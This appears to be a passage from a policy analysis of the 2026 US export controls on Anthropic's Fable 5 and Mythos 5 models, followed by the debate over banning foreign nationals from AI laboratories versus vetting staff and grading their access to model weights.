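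### Two accounts of the cause

That evening, an administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have broken the model's safeguards had alarmed officials, who asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Two days later, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the concerns, Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

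Officials were less consistent about what would end the dispute. The one who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Another told the *Financial Times* that fixing the bypass could be enough. If the first official was right, Anthropic would have had to wait for the government even after fixing the bypass.

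Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. It said a demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that no tester had yet found a method that defeated the safeguards generally. It warned that recalling models over such findings would stop every developer from releasing new ones. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and transparent process.

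Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, but its technical argument had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter against the restrictions within two days, and the total later passed 150. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the *Financial Times* that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. She added that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models, which the order did not cover, to have similar capabilities.

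Kessler denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. He told the House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. But agencies in the department had reportedly approved Fable 5 only days before. Either the bypass quickly changed their view of the model, or the evaluation mattered less to the decision than Kessler implied.

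Even if the flaw was minor, Anthropic may have handled the government's warning badly. Whether it did depends on when officials first raised their concerns and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to respond. The House members asked Lutnick for this information.

Before the order, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The administration said the export order was unrelated, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, linked the two in a post on X. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

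Neither account includes any misconduct by a foreign employee. The stated worry was what outsiders could do with a model that had just gone on public sale, and the government used a law that sorts people by nationality. Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose. Officials may also have had insiders in mind. The order came as concern was growing in Washington that rivals might steal model weights, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, but the timing is only weak evidence of a motive.

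### The controls come off in two steps

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost every day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a leading role in the talks.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Organisations on an approved list could now use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

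So for the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use the version without the extra safeguards but not the one made for the public. This is easier to explain if the government was worried about public release than if it thought foreign employees were the main danger. The passages Axios quoted exempt these employees as a group and mention no checks on individuals. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had treated regular staff in much the same way, based on their employer.

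Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after what he described as an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Neither model now required a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Axios had noted after the second letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

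### Alarm at other laboratories

Foreign researchers at other companies had reason to worry too. The Information reported in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* that the industry had only just kept a bar on foreign employees out of the June executive order. Ten days after the president signed that order, the letter to Anthropic imposed much the same bar for two models.

That weekend, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said the situation was hard to read. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) summarised the message as reported by The Information.

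Albergotti argued within hours of the order that if it was real policy and not just revenge on Anthropic, other laboratories would face the same restrictions. Developing frontier models would then become unprofitable, and perhaps illegal, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. The claim about profit is plausible, since a developer would lose its foreign customers and, as Anthropic found, might be unable to serve its American ones.

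The claim about staff goes too far. Permanent residents could have kept working, and a laboratory could have applied for a licence for each visa holder, though applications are slow and officials can refuse them. The laboratories do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign or how many hold temporary visas, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a rule would have slowed frontier work or stopped it. The government did not find out either, because it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, in the first round of concessions.

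Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it did little to test his prediction.

By 1 July the government was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for new models. The standards would clarify who could use a model in the United States and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Reuters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft later that month, Fortune (2026) reported.

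### Allies cut off without warning

Allied governments had expected to use these models to defend their own networks, and the European Commission had gained access shortly before the order. The Commission said it was assessing the consequences for EU citizens. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the policy "cartoonish". He pointed out that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China was barring Britain from the best American models.

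The Group of Seven leaders met in Evian, France, the following week, and President Emmanuel Macron sought European access there through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He also met Amodei, but RUSI reports that their talks were inconclusive. The second letter adopted the idea of trusted partners, but the organisations that Anthropic said it could now supply with Mythos 5 were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

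RUSI argues that the episode strengthened calls in allied countries for AI systems of their own. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that the order proved Washington can withdraw access to American models within days, even from allies. But they doubt that many countries can afford to train frontier models, so they recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping openly available models in reserve.

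The order gives allied governments another reason to want their own citizens at home. A British researcher in San Francisco helps build models that Britain may suddenly lose access to, and she may lose access herself, as Anthropic's foreign staff did.

### What remains in force

The June controls no longer restrict anybody, but the withdrawal applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government can still send any developer a letter about another model, and Lutnick had reserved the right in his letter of 26 June to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

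Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more predictably by publishing a temporary listing that applies to every developer, once officials know which technical features worry them. A laboratory could then work out in advance which of its foreign employees needed licences. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of a model if they did not follow the voluntary process. In August five Democratic senators complained of the administration's "unpredictable approach".

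Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the threat more openly in October. He is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories. When an interviewer from The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, and cited earlier limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology as a precedent, as Stan reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026). He recalled that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. Michael was describing a way to discipline companies, but the next such letter could again lock out their foreign employees, regardless of their own conduct.

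## The case for excluding people by nationality

The June order excluded Anthropic's foreign staff as a by-product of a dispute about a model, but a group of Republican senators is campaigning specifically to exclude foreign scientists from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Although the campaign does not concern private companies, the senators' own statements are a good source of arguments for a nationality rule.

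### The senators' letter

On 13 January 2026, eleven senators wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, about the Genesis Mission, which the president had launched the previous November to put the seventeen national laboratories to work on AI. They included Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, and Mike Lee, who chairs the energy committee. The senators called the mission "a modern-day Manhattan Project" and asked Wright to deny Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". They argued that vetting these people first "is not a sufficient safeguard". Cotton's office published the letter as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026).

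The letter's figure of about 3,200 Chinese nationals for fiscal 2024 covers people the laboratories approved for access to their sites, information or technologies that year. It is not a count of employees or security clearances, although *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), a wire story carried by New Kerala, reported that all 3,200 had "received clearance". The figure leaves out permanent residents, who the senators thought might add hundreds or thousands more. It also does not show how many of the 3,200 worked on AI or had access to anything sensitive.

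Cotton and Lee broke down the fiscal 2025 figures in a second letter, which Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) released in June. Chinese nationals accounted for about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 formal jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, so the January figure may have covered those two categories and left out employees.

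### From government laboratories to AI companies

The senators had already written the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act, which would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all seventeen laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Existing law applies such a ban only at the weapons laboratories and does not cover Cubans. Cotton's office says in *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025) that the Intelligence Committee approved the legislation by 17 votes to none in the previous Congress. Lee's office says in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats were blocking the new bill in the energy committee as of June 2026.

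Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the national laboratories in the first Trump administration, supported the same extension at a Senate hearing in February 2025. He wanted to bar Chinese nationals by default and allow exceptions by waiver, Han reported in *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears*.

None of this would apply to the staff of a private AI company in its own offices. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them could access model weights, and which roles were "so sensitive that PRC nationals are not permitted to hold them" (Banks's office, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators did not propose a ban, and a company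 that named such roles might have been admitting to unlawful discrimination.

Two think-tank documents describe dangers at AI companies that could support the case for exclusion. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on more than 100 interviews by their firm, Gladstone AI, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Yet they want a national project to "vet, clear, and hire top talent from other countries". *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* is Mahmood's (2026) testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration. He called for compulsory security standards, protection for whistleblowers and mock attacks led by the National Security Agency, none of which distinguishes between staff by citizenship.

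The administration officials who reportedly wanted to bar foreign employees in June did not publish their reasons, so the strongest argument for a ban at private laboratories has to draw partly on the work of people who do not propose one.

### Pressure on citizens and their families

Supporters usually begin with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, submitted to the Senate energy committee in 2024, quotes it in translation as requiring citizens and organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and concludes that even well-intentioned researchers "may be legally obligated" to share information with their government. Others put it more strongly. Mahmood thinks the law leaves Chinese AI researchers in America "little choice but to comply". Cotton and Lee wrote that it binds every Chinese citizen "regardless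 of where they reside", and Dabbar told the Senate that citizens must hand over "all information when directed".

The quoted phrase does not mention handing over everything or citizens who live abroad, and lawyers dispute how far the duty reaches. The dispute matters less than these speeches suggest, because the danger would be much the same if China repealed the law. No American court would enforce such a duty against an engineer in California, and a security service that can reach the engineer's parents can put pressure on the engineer without a statute.

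The better argument is that the Chinese government can put pressure on Chinese nationals abroad through their relatives in China. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that this starts with small punishments for relatives, such as worse healthcare or a blocked career. They said it can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning family members or making them disappear, and finally to intimidating the target on American soil. A former security executive told them that when a power cut took most of the Berkeley campus offline, Chinese students in one dormitory panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that a mother's insulin might not arrive if they missed a check-in.

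Nobody can check that story, which comes from an unnamed official who heard it from colleagues. It also describes surveillance of students, not spying by them. There is better evidence that China pursues people abroad. The research group Freedom House has repeatedly ranked it among the governments that do so most aggressively, as the New Kerala story noted. Senator Susan Collins, a sponsor of the GATE Act, spoke of theft and sabotage that the scientists "may be pressured to undertake" by their home governments, but she did not accuse the scientists of disloyalty.

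Estimates of how many researchers are exposed are rough. A senior researcher at one frontier laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such laboratories were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of staff were Chinese nationals. Mahmood cites a finding that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and infers that the vast majority are still Chinese nationals. That inference is shaky because a Chinese degree doesn't establish nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens.

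Harris and Harris report that China also pressures ethnic Chinese who are U.S. citizens, particularly those with family or money on the mainland. Several former officers told them that Chinese intelligence looks for Chinese ethnicity more than nationality. If so, a nationality rule would miss many of the most likely targets, while excluding a Chinese citizen whose whole family has left China.

A rule based on ancestry would cover more of the targets, but it would be plainly discriminatory, and even people who take the threat very seriously reject it. Kaushik told the senators that research security "cannot be about targeting individuals based on ethnicity". At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Anna Puglisi, formerly the government's senior counterintelligence officer for East Asia,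 said that China's exploitation of its diaspora had to be countered while protecting the rights of ethnic Chinese people in the United States. The evidence on coercion supports concern about relatives and property within a rival's reach, and citizenship is a rough substitute for those ties.

### A loss that nobody can reverse

A company cannot recover a stolen secret by dismissing the thief. Harris and Harris argue that if a rival steals a model's weights, the victim's lead in training "instantly goes to zero", and that the victim falls behind if the rival has also made discoveries of its own. Methods can be stolen too. The laboratory researchers they interviewed generally believed that some single ideas could make training a frontier model ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Mahmood concludes that a company's secrets are "only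 as secure as the least trustworthy lab researcher" who knows them.

Some invented numbers show why this is a serious argument. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff who know a vital secret, and 200 of them are Chinese nationals. Each of the 200 has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and each of the other 800 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 24 percent. If the laboratory replaces the 200 with people from the lower-risk group, the chance falls to about 10 percent. So a supporter of exclusion can concede that nearly every Chinese researcher is loyal and still want a ban, as long as a leak would be bad enough. But the result depends on the tenfold difference between the groups, and none of these documents measures the real difference.

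The case for a ban also depends on insiders being the main way secrets leak. If hackers abroad have a 50 percent chance of getting the same secret, the ban lowers the total risk only from 62 to 55 percent. Mahmood describes a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, and he calls distillation, or training on an American model's replies, the preferred method of Chinese AI companies. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) adds chip smuggling and recruitment to this list. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the United States should respond partly by attracting and keeping more foreign talent.

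Supporters can reply that removing insiders may also make remote theft harder because, as Mahmood points out, an insider can tell hackers where to look and then hide the evidence. The arithmetic above treats insider and remote theft as separate, and to that extent it understates what a ban could do.

A thief who stole everything from an AI developer would gain at most that developer's lead, which is currently a matter of months. Supporters of exclusion speak of years, and Mahmood suggests that stolen trade secrets could let Chinese developers "leapfrog years of American research investment". But he also puts China only about seven months behind at the frontier, and Lohn puts the gap at about half a year. The thief would also need chips, and by an estimate that Mahmood cites, all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

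A few months could still be decisive if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves quickly. Harris and Harris expect something like this, and think that whoever first builds and controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) could gain a permanent advantage. People who share that forecast have reason to accept a damaging ban even if it reduces the risk only slightly. To anyone who doubts it, the loss looks more like those from other industrial espionage, which are expensive but recoverable.

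Some of the evidence is also weaker than the number of documents suggests. Mahmood's claim that states regularly steal frontier model weights comes from the Gladstone report, which attributes it to unnamed laboratory insiders. Banks and Grassley cite an April 2025 report, evidently the same one, on pressure against ethnic Chinese. Harris and Harris recommend assuming that the Chinese government already knows every method the American laboratories use, though they add, reasonably, that this is no excuse for leaking future ones. But if a ban protects only future discoveries, it is worth less than one that kept a secret safe from the start.

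### What vetting cannot see

The senators argued that vetting would fail because the Energy Department's counterintelligence office could not keep up with the number of applicants, China would disguise its links to them, and people with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another".

A shortage of investigators is a reason to hire more of them or to admit fewer visitors of every nationality. Disguised links are a harder problem, though all investigators deal with people who hide things. Compulsion is the strongest of these reasons for exclusion, because even a perfect background check could not predict it. Suppose an engineer with no debts, no official contacts and no wish to help any government joins a laboratory, and three years later someone acting for her home government puts pressure on her father. If she then passes on what she knows in a ten-minute conversation over dinner,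 no computer will record it.

Lee told the 2025 hearing that former researchers at the national laboratories were helping China develop hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, and submarines. China had recruited such scientists through schemes like the Thousand Talents Program, which offered good posts in China. This involves neither compulsion nor spying in the usual sense. An investigator cannot detect a decision that a researcher has not yet made, but barring the researcher at the start would have kept them from gaining the laboratory's knowledge.

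These are good objections to relying on one check at the time of hiring, but they do not show that a nationality rule is any better at identifying who poses a risk. The rule reduces the number of exposed people on the staff and does nothing about those who remain, so a laboratory that adopted it would still have to watch its staff.

Part of the Energy Department's trouble came from having no rule. When Dabbar took over, he found that laboratory researchers could legally hold a second job with the Chinese state. He stopped this by banning participation in foreign talent schemes. The ban is based on conduct rather than nationality, so it would apply equally to an American professor with a secret salary from Wuhan.

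### The appeal of a plain rule

Dabbar told the senators that the department's security orders gave political appointees, career officials and laboratory staff "too much flexibility and discretion". A laboratory director who wants to hire a brilliant physicist has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable, and a ban takes that decision away from the director. Officials can apply a ban quickly by checking passports, without revealing what they suspect or how they know it, and applicants cannot persuade them to make an exception.

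A rule excluding people by nationality would be hard for individuals to evade, but a foreign intelligence service could get around it by approaching somebody with an acceptable passport. That may take longer and cost more, which is a real benefit of the rule, but a determined state has the time and money to do it.

The rule also becomes less simple once it allows exceptions, and nearly everyone who proposes such a rule wants them. To grant a waiver under the GATE Act, the energy secretary would have to consult counterintelligence officials, certify that the benefits of admitting a named person outweighed the risks, and explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days. That amounts to individual vetting with a strong presumption of refusal. The waivers weaken the rule unless officials can judge these cases reliably, and if they can, it is harder to argue that vetting cannot work.

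A passport also doesn't show what people think of their government. The GATE Act exempts citizens and permanent residents but makes no separate exception for refugees or people with asylum, who normally wait at least a year before they can apply for a green card. An Iranian physicist who had fled to the United States to escape arrest would need a waiver to enter a publicly funded laboratory there. Senator Martin Heinrich, the energy committee's senior Democrat, reminded the 2025 hearing that the Manhattan Project had relied on Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from enemy countries.

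Supporters can answer that a dissident's relatives may be the easiest to threaten, because the state already watches them. This is probably true in some cases, so the people with the strongest reasons to resist a hostile government may also be the ones it can hurt most. A passport check cannot show whether someone's reasons to resist outweigh their vulnerability to threats.

### How wide a ban

"Exclude foreigners" can mean several policies, and an argument strong enough for a narrow one may be too weak for a broad one.

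| Choice | What the narrower version needs | What the wider version also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of rival states, or all foreigners | Rival states can coerce their citizens, and vetting misses it | Allies' citizens are dangerous too, or sorting by country is not worth the trouble |
| A government project, or every frontier laboratory | A leak from the project would do lasting harm | Leaks from private research would too, citizens can fill the posts, and those shut out will not strengthen a rival |
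| New hires, or present staff as well | Newcomers would learn secrets worth protecting | What present staff have yet to learn matters more than what they already know |

The risk of coercion is a reason to worry about China, Russia or Iran, but a poor reason to exclude a Canadian, whose government is unlikely to imprison her relatives if she refuses to steal model weights. A ban on all foreigners needs another justification, such as a belief that friendly states also spy. Harris and Harris think that other powers besides China have probably penetrated the laboratories. The GATE Act would not cover the Saudi engineer whom the FBI arrested in October, even if he had no green card, because Saudi Arabia is not on its list of countries. But a ban on all foreigners would have turned away about five times as many visiting scientists from the national laboratories in fiscal 2023 as a ban on Chinese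 and Russian nationals. Cotton's office counted 40,000 foreign scientists who visited that year, of whom about 8,000 were Chinese or Russian.

Permanent residents are a difficult case for every version of the argument. The GATE Act exempts them, while the January letter treats them as a further danger, and The Washington Times (2026) read it as a call to expel "resident aliens" too. If the worry is that China could pressure a researcher through a mother in Chengdu, a green card doesn't change that, so the bill's exemption is hard to justify by its sponsors' own argument. It makes more sense as a concession to people who have committed to living in the United States.

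A ban is easiest to defend in a government project, where the state chooses a limited number of people for work it has decided to keep secret. Genesis falls between such a project and a commercial laboratory, because the senators' ban would also cover unclassified research. To extend the ban to every frontier laboratory, supporters would have to show that ordinary commercial research is as sensitive as secret government work. They would also have to show that the laboratories could manage without the people they lost, and that those people would not join a rival.

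Excluding current staff carries the greatest risk of strengthening a rival, because they know the most and dismissal may give them a grievance. But anyone who believes that China can coerce any of its citizens has no obvious reason to trust those already inside, so the GATE Act would cut off even people who already had approval when it became law. The Commerce Department's 2024 controls on quantum computing spared most such staff. Banning only new hires avoids the immediate damage, but as long as employees exposed to coercion remain, the laboratory has to rely on vetting that the senators consider inadequate.

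## The case for vetting individuals and grading their access

Writing in Just Security in July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who support vetting, agree with the senators that a foreign employee with access to raw weights or a powerful unreleased model can pose a real risk. But they object to judging that risk by nationality. They argue that agencies should base their decisions on "an individual's contacts and conduct" and that laboratories should scrutinize most closely the people whose access could do the most harm.

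Security specialists reached similar proposals by asking how to stop a state from stealing model weights. RAND's 2024 study prioritised reducing the number of people with access to the weights, which leaves a spy fewer targets of any nationality. Thiergart and colleagues named their draft standard, SL5, after the highest of RAND's security levels. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends adapting the government's background checks for laboratory staff. Sella Nevo, one of its senior authors, also worked on the RAND study and had already included personnel security in the national programme proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

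### How a technology control plan works

Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have employed foreigners around export-controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, the written access procedures that officials often attach to export licences. According to Khawam and Schnabel, BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

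A laboratory would start by listing what it has and marking which items export law controls. An aircraft company can do this by going through its drawings, but an AI model can produce controlled information that no file contains. An earlier Just Security article gives as examples code for guiding a missile and schematics for a radar component. The list therefore has to include models that might produce such information, as well as weights and source code.

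The laboratory then works out which of these items each job requires. Federal agencies similarly set the level of vetting by how much damage someone in the job could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to reassess every job once a year and whenever its duties change.

The laboratory screens people only after that, with a light check for a recruiter and a long one for somebody who will handle weights. It also has to separate its rooms and computer systems, or the grades will not restrict access. In the SL5 draft, only people with the highest grade may enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

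Most industries keep access records of who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel want laboratories to log what employees type into internal models and what the models reply. Such logs deter misuse and help detect violations, and a company will need them if it reports its own breach to the government. They would also contain some of the most dangerous answers the models have given, so the laboratory would have to guard them.

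Finally, the laboratory trains its staff and checks whether the plan is working. The State Department's checklist for foreign companies, *Dual/Third National Rule*, includes special training for key staff, such as those in human resources, and keeping records for at least five years.

Under such a plan Jun, the Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, might work on improving an unreleased model's programming ability while the laboratory logged his prompts, but he could not copy the weights. If his project needed technology on the Commerce list, the laboratory might have to get a licence for him first. Khawam and Schnabel expect that most employees will never need controlled information.

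### Grades of access

Khawam and Schnabel outline three levels of scrutiny. The laboratory would check only the immigration status of most staff and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. It would review the foreign contacts of anyone who uses unreleased models or tests whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face ongoing checks, based on the criteria for security clearances.

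Thiergart and colleagues ask much more of ordinary staff. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form used for security clearance applications. The laboratory would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest of their five levels and every 13 months at the highest.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, audits of computer accounts | Confidentiality and monitoring |
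| 3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Also special rules for custodians of weights, and restrictions after leaving |

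Under this draft, two authorised people, one of whom must hold level 5, have to approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because they doubt that private vetting can catch a sophisticated spy. The rule also addresses part of the senators' objection that no background check can foresee coercion, since an engineer whose father is in danger cannot copy the weights alone. It does not prevent her from describing a training method to someone outside the lab.

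### The test of "substantive contacts"

For the middle grade, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The test comes from a rule that took effect in August 2011, which lets approved foreign companies share American military technology with some employees who hold another nationality. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* describes two ways to qualify. Either the company's own government has given the employee a security clearance, or the company screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, keeps a security plan, and has the employee sign a confidentiality agreement.

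Substantive contacts include regular travel to a restricted country, business ties there, and continuing contact with its agents or nationals. An older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations also lists keeping a home in the country or receiving a salary from it. Under the current wording, as reproduced by FindLaw, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". But the company must presume that an employee with such contacts might pass the technology on, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

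The rule covers only employees of foreign organisations, so an American laboratory could adopt a similar procedure but could not rely on the rule itself. As written, it would allow a British arms company to screen an engineer with Chinese nationality and then show him American technical data, which an American laboratory could not, in practice, show Jun.

Under this test, nearly every Chinese employee with family at home would also start with a presumption against them, because even a weekly call to a mother in Chengdu is continuing contact with a Chinese national. A laboratory that adopted the list without the presumption could treat the call as a reason to ask questions, such as whether anyone has approached the mother and whether the employee would report it.

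### Who would do the vetting

Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment. Government investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and social media, and a candidate who lies to them may be breaking the law. *AI Security Priorities* describes two ways the government could help laboratories with vetting. The government could extend ordinary clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Only the selected checks would be much use for foreign researchers, since clearances are almost entirely for citizens.

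The experts behind the agenda ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their top ten for importance. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Officials already have permission to help AI companies vet their staff. On 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, so the help is optional for both companies and agencies.

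The deadline fell on 3 October. The following month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, and that some executives called the help one-sided. The article is about protection from espionage in general and does not establish whether any agency has begun to vet laboratory staff.

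The case for government help is strong, because a laboratory defending itself against a foreign state needs some of the information its own government has. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told a congressional hearing in July that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. He called for a rethink of counterintelligence because government no longer holds all the keys, according to Defense One (2026).

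### California's disclosure law

Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report to make decisions about staff. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

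Tom Lyons, a CIA veteran who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, objected to these duties in his April 2026 *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

The main legal difficulty in investigating candidates is their right to a copy of the report. The law does not forbid the inquiry, and asking a candidate for permission does little harm, since candidates for government clearances also know they are being investigated. But suppose an investigator discovers that a candidate's former flatmate works for a foreign security service. If the candidate is a spy, the people who sent him would learn from his copy how much the investigator knows, and perhaps who talked.

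Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around this problem. The government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the findings to itself, and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The override would remove only the procedural requirements that cause the problem and leave the other protections in place.

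Even a narrow override would remove a check on errors. A candidate who can read the report may notice that the investigator has confused two people who share a common name. If Congress removed the candidate's right to read it, somebody else would have to look for such mistakes.

The Act is only one of several obstacles. The questions Thiergart and colleagues have not resolved include how California's privacy laws and an Illinois law on biometric data apply to monitoring.

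### What laboratories do now

The companies have been hiring their own counterintelligence staff. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip company Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that companies can't find as many experienced people as they want.

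These figures do not separate new staff who watch colleagues from those who track outside hackers. Anthropic recruits both. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese account of the job advertisements, the company's threat-intelligence engineers study groups that might attack it, and its internal-risk staff conduct sensitive interviews.

OpenAI has quickly raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it wanted one with three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026, Huxiu reports, it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance, for a base salary of up to $500,000. The clearance requirement in effect limits the job to US citizens, so one of the people who investigate OpenAI's foreign staff will almost certainly be American.

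Laboratories also restrict access within their buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, as Constantin reported from a *Financial Times* investigation. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. In the filing for its share sale, it told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined.

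The largest laboratories already use parts of the system that Khawam and Schnabel recommend. They do not publish their criteria or the number of people they have refused, and outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese engineer at Anthropic is judged by the same standards as a British one.

### What a background check can miss

A laboratory may not know what to look for. For example, it might see only that a candidate studied under a distinguished professor, while American intelligence knows that the professor recruits for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suspect that laboratories will need the government's help to resist the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that even with that help, reaching RAND's highest level of security would take at least five years.

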